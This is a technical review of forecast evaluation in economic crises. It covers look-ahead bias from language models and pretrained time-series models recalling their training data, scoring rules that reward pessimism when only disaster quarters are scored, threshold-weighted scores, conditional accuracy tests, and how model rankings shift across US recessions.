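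The yearly averages suggest that recall is stronger for crises. For share prices, in a sample that starts in 2012, the average peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. For companies' investment spending, it peaked at 0.050 in 2020, with a second peak of 0.045 in 2008. Gao and colleagues attribute the peaks to heavy news coverage. But even in 2008 and 2020, the model seldom committed to an answer about investment. The averages measure how readily the model answers, not its accuracy, and they concern individual companies. For national statistics, Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often reproduced past values almost exactly, even when told to respect a historical cutoff.

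The next step tests whether recall affects the forecasts. The model reads a news headline and rates it good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. The regression is

$$Y = \beta_1 F + \beta_2 L + \beta_3\,(F \times L) + e ,$$

where $Y$ is the next day's return, $F$ is the rating and $L$ is lookahead propensity. A positive $\beta_3$ means that the ratings predict returns better on days the model recalls. Over 2012–2023, a rating one step higher predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher when $L$ was zero and 0.30 points higher when $L$ was one. In 2024 the extra effect was no longer statistically significant, but a rating one step higher still predicted a return 0.44 points higher. The model could therefore extract useful information from headlines about days it had not seen. The results for investment spending were similar.

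The lack of significance in 2024 is weak confirmation, because the model recalled almost nothing that year and $L$ varied little. The extra effect before 2024 could also arise without recall, because prices often move a lot on days with heavy coverage, so the same rating would go with larger returns. These two explanations are especially hard to separate in crises, which combine heavy coverage with large price moves.

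Even partial recall can decide a score if it is concentrated in a crisis. Gao and colleagues treat a contaminated forecast as the best possible honest forecast plus a share $s$ of the surprise that followed. If the surprise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error falls from $\sigma^2$ to

$$(1-s)^2\,\sigma^2 .$$

Suppose a model has an MSE of 1 in 36 calm quarters and 36 in four crisis quarters, which gives an overall MSE of 4.5. If memorized training data halves the model's error in each crisis quarter and leaves its other errors unchanged, its crisis MSE falls to 9 and its overall MSE falls by 60%, to 1.8.

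### Hiding the date

At least one test on past data found no sign of look-ahead bias. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o economic announcements from 1996 to 2024 without their dates and asked whether each would strengthen or weaken the country's currency. A trading strategy based on the answers was profitable, and four checks found no sign that memory explained the profits. GPT-4o guessed the year of an announcement correctly only 5.6% of the time on average, compared with 3.4% for random guesses among the 29 years.

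Another check compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. GPT-3.5 did no worse relative to GPT-4o in the two years that only GPT-4o's training data covered. Izadyar also prompted GPT-4o to recall past monthly currency returns and built a portfolio from the answers. That portfolio's returns were unrelated to those of the strategy.

Hiding the date from a model is easy, but it probably works least well in a crisis. A report that US unemployment had jumped by ten points to 14.7% could only refer to April 2020. A model could have a low average success rate at guessing years and still easily identify a few announcements.

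### Pretrained models of numerical series

Pretrained time-series models learn from series such as electricity use, web traffic, retail sales and economic data, and can forecast a new series without further fitting. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026; first posted in 2024) tested six of them on 120 monthly US series. Over 1985–2019, only Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos were competitive with an AR(1). These three did about as well as a BVAR and a factor model, or slightly worse.

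The pretrained models did relatively better from 2020 to 2022, but Carriero and colleagues caution that the models' training data cover the pandemic. The training data for three of the six models, including Moirai, also contain much of the database used in the test.

To see how much such hindsight could improve forecasts, they fitted the older models, the BVAR and the factor model, to all the data up to December 2022 and then "forecast" 1985–2019 again. Both models now beat the AR(1) for most series and horizons, and they did much better than the pretrained ones. So when a pretrained model only ties with an ordinary BVAR, the tie may overstate its skill. The test does not measure how much the pretrained models gained from hindsight, because a BVAR fitted directly to these series uses them far more intensively than a model trained mostly on other subjects.

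TimesFM's success in forecasting the 2007–09 housing collapse is hard to interpret. Twelve months ahead, its RMSE for the typical housing series was about 44% below the AR(1)'s, mainly because it predicted the collapse. Its listed training data do not include the US database, but they include Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which could contain traces of the same events.

### The claim of resilience through COVID

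In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested Chronos, Moirai and another pretrained model, TimeGPT, on annual growth in New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors. They used the models "zero-shot", meaning without first fitting them to New Zealand data, to forecast one quarter ahead over 1999 to 2024. They concluded that the models were "broadly resilient" during the pandemic.

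That description applies best to Moirai. From 2020 to 2022, its largest version's forecasts of national GDP growth had an average absolute error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for a forecast that growth would stay at its latest value. But this version's error had been only 0.15 points in the previous three years, so it rose about seventeenfold. Two of the three Moirai versions were significantly more accurate than ARIMA, a standard statistical model, though none was significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast. Chronos and TimeGPT did not differ significantly in accuracy from either ARIMA or the no-change forecast.

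Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the test series. Moirai first appeared in March 2024, so at most three of the 101 quarters came after its release. The models received only past growth figures, which contain no sign that a government is about to impose a lockdown. Those figures can help predict the rebound a year later, when annual growth is measured against the low output of the lockdown. An average over twelve quarters combines the lockdown and the rebound, so Moirai's lead could reflect memorized data, sensible use of the growth figures, or both.

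The finding is therefore weak evidence that Moirai would cope with a new crisis. Testing a version trained only on data from before 2020 would be much more informative. The study also compares Moirai with forecasting models used by New Zealand's central bank, but that comparison ends in early 2019.

### MACROCAST

MACROCAST, the small pretrained model that Carriero and colleagues built for economic forecasting, avoids the problem by never training on data from after the forecast date. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series containing trends, cycles, sudden jumps and regime shifts, so that it could learn general patterns without any real economic data.

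They then adapted MACROCAST separately to each data vintage. A single vintage contains too little data to train a neural network, so they generated artificial economic histories. For a forecast made in September 2008, they fitted factor models, BVARs and autoregressions to the figures published by then and used the fitted models to simulate histories. They made other histories by rearranging blocks of the real data, then trained MACROCAST further on both kinds.

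MACROCAST has about one million coefficients, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, the newer version of Chronos. Carriero and colleagues had to run the first stage only once, which took about 28 hours on one graphics processor. Adapting the model to a new vintage takes less than 45 minutes, including nine minutes of training.

The gains were widespread but usually small. MACROCAST had a lower RMSE than the AR(1) for 86% of the 123 series one month ahead and about 75% twelve months ahead. Its median RMSE was 2.9% below the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 0.5% below it twelve months ahead. Chronos-2's median RMSE was 2.3% and 0.4% below the AR(1)'s at the same horizons. The largest gain among the main indicators was for payroll employment, where MACROCAST's RMSE was 25% below the AR(1)'s one month ahead.

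For the typical series, then, a model can match Chronos-2 without hindsight. Housing is the clearest exception. Twelve months ahead, Chronos-2's median RMSE for housing series was 24% below the AR(1)'s, while MACROCAST's was only 8% below. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the larger models' broader training data may explain part of the gap. Chronos-2 may have learned more from that data about how such series behave, or it may have seen traces of the housing collapse. They also cite a 2026 comparison in which Chronos-2's lead over a BVAR was largest in crises, which would be expected under either explanation.

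MACROCAST's own record in crises is limited. Carriero and colleagues left January to June 2020 out of the scoring, so their results don't measure how well it would have forecast the start of the pandemic. It forecast the federal funds rate much better than the AR(1) in 2008–09 but substantially worse in 2022–23, when the Fed raised rates steadily and the AR(1) tracked the rise well.

Some hindsight also remains in the design of the artificial series. They include sudden spikes and changes of regime, and the people who wrote the generating programs had lived through 2008 and 2020. Carriero and colleagues reply that no real economic data enter this stage. The model therefore cannot memorize particular figures from it, but past crises may still have influenced which patterns the designers included.

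### What a clean test costs

The main ways to prevent look-ahead bias differ greatly in cost, and each leaves something important untested.

| Remedy | Main cost | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Train a language model only on text up to a given date | A separate training run for each date | The larger models that people actually use |
| Train on artificial series and dated vintages | About a day of computing, then under an hour per vintage | Forecasts that depend on reading the news |
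| Wait for new events | Years of delay | How the model would have handled past crises |

A language model trained only on text from before 2008 would come closest to a real forecaster of that time. Gao and colleagues cite a recent model of this kind with four billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama-3.3, trained on a trillion words and word fragments filtered by date. Eliseev and Seleznev describe earlier ones as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern models, which lowers their quality. If such a model forecasts 2008 badly, its small size could be as much the cause as its lack of hindsight. Filtering by date can also fail when someone has edited an old web page without changing its date.

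Waiting to test a model on data from after its release ensures that it can't recall the outcomes from training, and this works well when outcomes arrive every day. Gao and colleagues had 7,568 headlines from 2024 alone. Quarterly GDP provides only four outcomes a year, and Eliseev and Seleznev think there are still too few economic data from after the models' release to judge their accuracy with confidence.

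US recessions have come only about once every seven years. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the top ten models in a popular ranking have rarely been out for more than two months. Most language models will therefore be obsolete before researchers can test them on a new recession. Researchers could keep copies of today's open models and test them in the next recession, but by then forecasters would probably be using different ones.

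## Why scoring forecasts only on disasters rewards pessimists

An economist can keep later data out of a model and still use hindsight in choosing which quarters to score. If she scores only the quarters in which output fell, a forecaster who always predicts a slump will do well, because the test leaves out every false alarm. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how honest forecasters are bound to look bad after a disaster under this kind of scoring, while those who exaggerate look wise.

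Correctly predicting a crisis is unreliable evidence of superior forecasting skill, although newspapers treated it as such after the 2008 crisis. Denrell and Fang, cited by Lerch and colleagues, found that in the *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists, the forecasters who did best on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

### A simulation in which the best forecast is known

Lerch and colleagues generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part:

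$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\mu) = \tfrac13, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = \sigma^2 = \tfrac23 .$$

Both parts average zero. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts it. The uninformed forecaster always forecasts zero, and the extremist knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5 to it. High values represent disasters here.

| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes |
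|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's MSE is about ten times the ideal forecaster's over all outcomes, but it is the lowest of the three over the largest 5% of outcomes.

An outcome reaches the top 5% partly because its predictable part was high and partly because chance pushed it higher, and the ideal forecaster can foresee only the predictable part. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. The predictable part makes up a third of that, or 0.69, so the ideal forecast is too low by 1.37 on average. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19 in the same cases, which is too high by only 1.13.

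The same point follows from two conditional means. Write $X$ for the ideal forecast. Then

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = x, \qquad E[X \mid Y = y] = (1-\sigma^2)\,y .$$

Outcomes average 1 across all the cases in which the ideal forecast was 1, but if an economist selects only the cases in which the outcome was 3, the ideal forecasts average only 1. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts average daily sales for thousands of items, with every forecast above zero. For each item that sold nothing that day, the forecast was too high, however good the forecasting system.

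Looking only at more extreme cases makes this worse. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, points out that raising the threshold either raises the average outcome or leaves it unchanged, while the ideal forecast doesn't change. A growing shortfall in the worst cases therefore doesn't prove that a model fails under extreme conditions.

The simulation also allows a rough calculation of how much exaggeration pays. Adding a constant $b$ to the ideal forecast changes its MSE on the largest 5% of outcomes by about

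$$b^2 - 2b\,(2.06\,\sigma^2) .$$

When two thirds of the variance is unpredictable ($\sigma^2 = 2/3$), any $b$ up to about 2.7 improves the score on the extreme cases. Even a modest exaggeration of 0.5 halves the MSE in those cases, but it raises the MSE over all outcomes from 0.67 to about 0.92. If only a tenth of the variance is unpredictable, $b$ has to be below about 0.4 to help, and the extremist scores much worse.

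The problem is therefore most serious when outcomes are hard to predict, and Lerch and colleagues name macroeconomic forecasting as a likely case. The SPF's forecasts three quarters ahead explained about 1% of the variation in US growth, which supports this view. The problem is much less serious for a nowcast made after most of the quarter's data have arrived.

### What this means for recession windows

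Economists choose recession windows after the fact, because output fell. In those windows, a good growth forecast will look too optimistic and a permanent pessimist will look skilful. The table shows how much forecasters' scores depend on which quarters the economist includes. It compares the one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2008–09 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) with those of an invented pessimist who forecasts growth of −3%, at an annual rate, in every quarter.

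| Quarters scored | SPF, MSE | Always −3%, MSE |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 in which output fell | 18.6 | 7.2 |
| All 6 from 2008 Q1 to 2009 Q2 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| The same 6 plus 2009 Q4 | 12.7 | 21.5 |

The pessimist easily beats the SPF on the quarters when output fell. The two tie when the first half of 2008 is added, when the third official estimates still showed growth, and adding a single quarter of recovery puts the SPF far ahead. In an ordinary quarter with growth of 2.5%, the pessimist's squared error would be about 30.

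The same problem affects some of the older evidence. Zarnowitz found that growth forecasts for the recession quarters of 1971–85 were too high by an average of 2.9 points. If growth in those quarters was four points below its usual rate, and two thirds of the variation in growth was unpredictable, an ideal forecaster's predictions would still have been about 2.7 points too high on average. The forecasters may have made avoidable mistakes, but the size of the average error doesn't prove that they did.

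A window that covers a whole episode, including the run-up and the recovery, is safer because it contains quarters in which pessimism was wrong. It still leaves out periods such as 2022–23, when the warning signs of a recession appeared but no recession followed. Scoring every quarter of three famous crises will miss false alarms like the one Goulet Coulombe found in his later window.

Comparing models is also safer when the test reports their false alarms, as Chung's did, or scores expansions and recessions separately. The euro-area factor model that did so well in recessions was only slightly worse than the historical mean in expansions, so its forecasts can't have been pessimistic all the time. Without such figures, a record of successes means little. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) imagines a flood model that gets the starting dates of the last three large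 floods right to within a day. An agency pays for an emergency response to the model's next warning, but no flood comes. It turns out that the model had predicted ten floods over the period in which those three happened.

### Scores that stress the tail and count every quarter

A central bank may still have good reason to care more about forecasts of a collapse than about forecasts of ordinary growth. But it is hard to give collapses more weight without rewarding forecasts that exaggerate the risk.

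The obvious method is to multiply each quarter's score by a weight that is larger when output falls. This fails even for density forecasts. Suppose a score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan that multiplying it by a weight $w(y)$, which depends on the outcome $y$, destroys this property. If $g$ is the forecaster's true density, the best one to announce becomes

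$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz} .$$

Scoring only the quarters in which output falls means setting $w$ to one in those quarters and zero in all others. Under the formula, the forecaster's best strategy is then to announce the distribution that growth would have if a fall were certain, even if the true risk of a fall is 1%.

Gneiting and Ranjan's solution is to put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that a forecast gives to growth of $z$ or less. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

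$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is one if growth turned out to be $z$ or less, and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. For each threshold, the squared term compares the stated probability of growth that low with what happened. Setting $w$ to one below zero and to zero above it restricts the comparison to thresholds for falling output, but every quarter gets a score, including those in which output grew.

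Suppose growth will be either −4% or 2%. One forecaster puts the chance of the fall at 10% and another at 90%, so between −4 and 0 the first has $F = 0.1$ and the second has $F = 0.9$. If output grows, the indicator is zero over that range, so the first forecaster scores $4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$ and the second $4 \times 0.9^2 = 3.24$. If output falls, the scores swap.

| Stated chance of a fall | Score if output falls | Score if output grows | Average if output falls in 1 quarter in 10 |
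|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.24 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 3.24 | 2.92 |

The alarmist scores much better than the honest forecaster on the falling quarters alone, but worse over all quarters. More generally, stating a probability $p$ every quarter gives an average score of $4\,[\,0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9p^2\,]$, which is lowest when $p = 0.1$. The weight also works as intended in good quarters, since forecasting 3% growth instead of 2% would not change any of these scores.

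The calculation is easy to program. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) explains that the threshold-weighted score equals the ordinary CRPS of the transformed forecasts and outcomes. With this weight, the economist replaces every growth figure above zero with zero and then computes the CRPS as usual.

In the simulation, a weighted score of this kind restored the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the ideal forecast, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist. The distinction also matters for interpreting the results of Ferreira and colleagues, whose two tail-weighted scores gave conflicting results for the pandemic. Their log score appears to weight outcomes, which would reward a model for overstating the probability of extreme outcomes, so the CRPS is the safer guide.

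Lerch and colleagues said there was no obvious equivalent for point forecasts. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, later provided one by splitting the squared error into parts. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the part that concerns growth below zero is

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} (y-x)^2 & \text{if both are below zero,}\\ y^2 & \text{if only the outcome is,}\\ x^2 + 2|x|\,y & \text{if only the forecast is,}\\ 0 & \text{if neither is.}\end{cases}$$

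The third line is the penalty for a false alarm. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting anything other than the mean of her distribution. Over the six quarters from the start of 2008, this part of the squared error averages 10.1 for the SPF and 11.6 for the forecaster who always says −3%, so the SPF does better on the same outcomes where the pessimist had seemed better.

If a short test period contains no disaster, these scores favour whichever forecaster gave disaster the lowest probability. In the two-outcome example, a forecaster who rules out a fall scores zero in every good quarter and beats the honest one. With a true risk of 10% and independent quarters, a five-year window will contain no fall about 12% of the time. A weighted score applied to the calm years before 2007 would probably have favoured models that understated the risk of disaster.

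Weighted scores also do not make up for scarce data. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, Diebold-Mariano tests based on weighted scores detected the better forecast no more reliably than tests based on ordinary scores, and sometimes less reliably. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighted scores are still useful when the user cares about only one range of outcomes. A model that forecasts recessions well and booms badly may suit a bank supervisor, but an ordinary score could lead the supervisor to reject it.

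### US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues then tested four models on US data from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011, using the vintages available at the time. The models were an ordinary autoregression, an ordinary VAR, and a version of each in which the coefficients and the volatility of the shocks change over time. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts of GDP growth in the current quarter, made before any official figure for that quarter was available. The middle column includes only quarters when growth was below 0.1% (not annualized), about a tenth of the sample.

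| | All quarters | Weak quarters only | Threshold-weighted, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| Autoregression, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| VAR | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| VAR, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |

The changing autoregression scores best over all quarters but loses its lead when only quarters of weak growth count. The difference is tiny in this column but large in the log scores for forecasts three quarters further ahead, where the changing version scores 3.32 and the ordinary version 2.01. The changing version ranks first again on the threshold-weighted score, which also emphasises weak growth.

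None of these models was designed to be pessimistic. The ordinary autoregression probably does well because it assumes constant volatility and generally has wider forecast ranges. Wide ranges reduce accuracy in calm quarters but help when an extreme outcome occurs, so a test that leaves out the calm quarters misses the loss of accuracy.

The inflation results are a clearer warning sign. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared more accurate a year ahead than for the current quarter. The ordinary autoregression had a CRPS of 0.157 a year ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. Over all quarters, its year-ahead forecasts were less accurate, as one would expect, with a CRPS of 0.187 compared with 0.167 for the current quarter.

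### Choosing quarters by what forecasters could see

An economist studying difficult periods can also select them using information available on the forecast date, such as tight credit. The sample will then include periods of tight credit in which nothing went wrong. An ideal forecast is correct on average in any sample chosen this way.

Forecasters must not be able to manipulate the rule that decides which periods are scored. Taggart describes a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, only in hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. B's developers can then make it forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, A's developers can avoid the comparison by capping its forecasts at 19.9 mm. Choosing the hours with an indicator that doesn't depend on either system's forecasts avoids both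 problems.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, turned this idea into a formal test. Let $d_{t+1}$ be model A's squared error minus model B's in the next quarter. The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether $d$ averages zero over the whole window. Giacomini and White ask whether

$$E[d_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t] = 0 ,$$

that is, whether anyone could have told in advance which model would be more accurate. The economist picks a short list of indicators $h_t$, for instance a constant and a measure of credit conditions, and multiplies each by the later difference in errors to get $Z_{t+1} = h_t\,d_{t+1}$. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the test statistic is

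$$T = n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z , \qquad \hat\Omega = \frac1n \sum Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1}' ,$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of $Z_{t+1}$ over $n$ forecasts. With two indicators, a value above 5.99 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level.

If the test rejects its null hypothesis, the indicators can help choose a model for the next quarter. In the earlier example, the squared errors of the two invented models differed by −0.2 in 36 calm quarters and by 27 in four crisis quarters. If credit was tight before eight of the forty quarters, including all four in the crisis, the difference averages 13.4 after tight credit and −0.2 otherwise. A forecaster would then use model B when credit is tight and model A the rest of the time. The 13.4 average already includes the four false alarms, when tight credit preceded a calm quarter.

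Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that the hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy is almost never true. With squared errors, it holds only if the best possible forecast lies exactly halfway between A's and B's in every period. Both models have estimated coefficients, so for that to happen, the economy would have to respond to the economists' past estimation errors. Rejecting the hypothesis is therefore less informative than it seems, and the size of the difference in accuracy matters more.

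They also examined how the simple form of the test performs when researchers use it to ask whether two models are equally accurate on average. In one simulation with occasional large negative shocks, like recessions, it wrongly rejected equal accuracy about 17% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. A Diebold-Mariano test did so 16% of the time. Splitting the forecasts into blocks and comparing the block averages brought the rate down to 5%. But with two blocks, the test statistic has to exceed 12.7, so a model whose whole advantage came from one crisis could not pass.

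### Letting the data set the threshold

Researchers who compare models in tight and easy credit have to decide where one ends and the other begins. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, estimate the dividing line. In their simplest version,

$$d_{t+1} = a + \theta\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t \ge \gamma\} + u_{t+1} ,$$

where $S_t$ is an indicator such as credit conditions, $\gamma$ is the unknown threshold and $u$ is noise. The average difference between the models is $a$ below the threshold and $a + \theta$ above it. The test asks whether both $a$ and $\theta$ are zero.

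They compute a test statistic for every threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the indicator, then use the largest value or an average. Searching over many thresholds makes a large value more likely by luck, so they simulate how large the result would get if the models were equally good. In their simulations, the new test detected cases in which each model was better half the time, while a test of average accuracy almost never did.

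They applied it to monthly forecasts of US industrial production from 1971 to 2019. The benchmark was an autoregression, and each competing model added one predictor to it. The indicator was a Chicago Fed index of financial conditions. Two predictors improved the forecasts when conditions were tight. The table gives the MSE relative to the autoregression's.

| Added predictor | Share of months classed as tight | Relative MSE, tight | Relative MSE, other months |
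|---|---|---|---|
| Job vacancies per unemployed person | 36% | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| New orders for durable goods | 16% | 0.97 | 1.10 |

Neither predictor reduced the MSE over the whole period, so an economist looking only at the average would have discarded both. The gains in tight months were real but small, at 6% and 3%. The vacancy measure also helped outside recessions, in the mid-1980s and late 1990s. Of the other six predictors, five gave no significant result and consumer credit made the forecasts worse.

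The threshold made a large difference. For new orders, the usual threshold of zero on the index showed no significant advantage in tight months, while the estimated threshold of 0.767 did. But Odendahl and colleagues estimated that threshold from the full history, so a forecaster in 1980 could not have used it.

The indicator can also introduce hindsight. In a second application, Odendahl and colleagues found that the term spread improved forecasts of stock returns when GDP growth was low, including in 148 months outside official recessions. They measured growth with monthly estimates published in January 2021. Other vintages gave the same result, but investors in the 1970s had none of them. The term spread was also the only one of seven predictors for which the test rejected equal accuracy. If the seven tests were independent and none of the predictors had any value, at least one test would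 reject at the 5% level about 30% of the time.

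## Whether the same models win in every recession, and what a few episodes can prove

Wieland and Wolters (2010), in *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, compared six models' forecasts in five US recessions, and the ranking changed almost every time. A model that was better than its rivals at forecasting crises in general should do well in most of them.

### Six models in five recessions

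Each quarter, Wieland and Wolters refitted every model to the data vintage available at the time and forecast the current quarter and the next four. They scored the forecasts against the figures published two quarters after the target date. Most of their five test windows run from four quarters before the end of a recession to four quarters after it, so they include the recovery as well as the downturn. Together, the windows contain 42 quarters.

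Four of the models use only output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. One is a BVAR, which forecasts each variable from the last four quarters of all three. The other three are small New Keynesian models, in which prices or wages adjust slowly and people form expectations about the future. The two larger models are both DSGE models, the Smets–Wouters model with seven variables and a Federal Reserve model with eleven. The table gives the RMSE for output growth two quarters ahead, in percentage points at an annual rate.

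| | 1980–81 | 1981–83 | 1990–92 | 2000–02 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, Del Negro–Schorfheide version | 5.56 | 4.09 | 3.08 | 2.23 | 4.78 |
| Small model, Wieland–Wolters version | 5.67 | 4.16 | 3.13 | 2.21 | 4.83 |
| Small model, Fuhrer version | 7.43 | 4.84 | 3.84 | 2.54 | 5.36 |
| Smets–Wouters DSGE | 5.24 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 2.29 | 4.89 |
| Federal Reserve DSGE | 5.77 | 4.59 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 4.85 |
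| BVAR | 8.69 | 5.72 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 5.05 |
| Average of the six forecasts | 5.70 | 4.31 | 2.99 | 2.29 | 4.94 |
| SPF | – | 4.11 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 4.11 |

Four models came first in at least one recession, and four came last in at least one. The Smets–Wouters model was the most accurate in both recessions of the early 1980s and the least accurate in 1990–92. The win in 2000–02 means little, because only 0.4 points separated the best model from the worst.

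The Smets–Wouters DSGE model had a lower RMSE than the BVAR in 1980–81 (5.24 against 8.69) but a higher one in 1990–92 (4.00 against 2.38). The Federal Reserve's DSGE model beat the BVAR in both periods, so these results don't support a general rule that DSGE models do better in severe recessions and BVARs in mild ones.

Wieland and Wolters suggest that the BVAR's four lags hurt it in volatile periods, because a sharp movement in output continues to affect its forecasts for several quarters. Suppose growth falls eight points below normal for one quarter. A model with a single lag and a coefficient of 0.3 forecasts growth 2.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 points below normal over the next four quarters. A model with four lags and coefficients of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 forecasts shortfalls of 2.4, 2.3, 2.8 and 2.6 points. The second model's forecasts are too low for a year if growth returns to normal at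 once, but much closer than the first model's if the slump lasts.

This explanation is plausible for the early 1980s but works less well for 2007–09. Output was also volatile then, but the BVAR was only slightly less accurate than the Smets–Wouters model two quarters ahead, and slightly more accurate three and four quarters ahead. Wieland and Wolters also offered the explanation after seeing the results, and with six models and five recessions, one can usually find some reason for each success and failure.

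The ranking also depends on what data the models are given about the current quarter. The six models used no data from that quarter, whereas professional forecasters could follow monthly figures and the news. When Wieland and Wolters gave the models the Greenbook's estimate of the current quarter, the BVAR's RMSE for 1981–83 fell from 5.72 to 4.09, while the Smets–Wouters model's rose from 4.06 to 4.22, which moved it from first place to last. A central bank that starts its model from a good nowcast could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the Smets–Wouters model from one that doesn't.

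Even two recessions a year apart can give conflicting results. For inflation two quarters ahead, the Federal Reserve's model was the least accurate of the six in 1980–81, with an RMSE of 2.57 points, and the most accurate in 1981–83, at 1.29. Economists usually treat the early 1980s as one episode, which hides this reversal.

### Picking the past winner

These results can be used to check whether past crises are a good guide to the next one. Suppose that before each recession, an economist picks the model with the lowest average RMSE in the earlier recessions in the table.

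| Recession | Model with the best earlier record | Its RMSE | Its rank among the six | Average of the six forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | Smets–Wouters DSGE | 4.06 | 1st | 4.31 |
| 1990–92 | Smets–Wouters DSGE | 4.00 | 6th | 2.99 |
| 2000–02 | Federal Reserve DSGE | 2.61 | 6th | 2.29 |
| 2007–09 | Small model, Del Negro–Schorfheide version | 4.78 | 1st | 4.94 |

The chosen model came first twice and last twice. Its RMSE averaged 3.86 over the four recessions, compared with 3.63 for the average of all six forecasts. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the same rule picked models that finished fourth, fifth, sixth and first, and again did worse than the average.

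The average forecast does well partly because its RMSE can never exceed the average of the individual RMSEs, and it is lower when the models err in different directions. In 1980–81, for example, its RMSE for the current quarter was 5.13, lower than any of the six models'. Two quarters ahead, it usually ranked near the middle. It is useful mainly because it avoids the worst results, such as the BVAR's 8.69, without the economist having to know in advance which model will fail.

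Averaging can't help when all the models make the same mistake. The six models generally missed the downturn of 2001, as did the SPF and the Greenbook. None of them predicted a fall in output using the data available in the third quarter of 2008. They were more useful once the worst was over, and from the second quarter of 2009 several forecast the recovery about as well as the SPF. Much of the ranking therefore reflects how well the models tracked recessions that had already begun rather than whether they predicted them.

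The exercise also gives the DSGE models some benefit of hindsight. Wieland and Wolters acknowledge that these models, unlike BVARs, did not exist in the 1980s or early 1990s.

### Rankings in 2008 and 2020

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* also shows, for twenty US series, that the financial crisis and the pandemic favoured different models. It compares a dynamic and a static factor model with a large BVAR whose shocks change in size over time. The common factors behind the series persist from one quarter to the next only in the dynamic model. The table shows the percentage by which each factor model's squared error was lower than the BVAR's one quarter ahead, so a negative figure means the factor model did worse. The crisis periods are 2008–09 and 2020–21, and "normal" covers the other quarters since 2000.

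| | Dynamic, normal | Dynamic, 2008–09 | Dynamic, 2020–21 | Static, normal | Static, 2008–09 | Static, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 7 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −122 | 6 |
| Industrial production | −23 | −6 | −25 | −61 | −88 | 7 |
| Housing starts | 6 | 36 | −32 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Federal funds rate | −32 | 57 | 46 | −48 | 49 | 58 |
| Five-year Treasury yield minus federal funds rate | 12 | 76 | 69 | 7 | 63 | 75 |

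For GDP, the static model's squared error was more than twice the BVAR's in the financial crisis but slightly below it in the pandemic. This difference resembles Wieland and Wolters' point about lags. Output fell for several quarters in a row in 2008–09, which suits a model in which movements persist. In 2020 it collapsed and then rebounded, so assuming persistence made forecasts worse. To choose between the two versions, an economist would need to know what kind of slump was coming.

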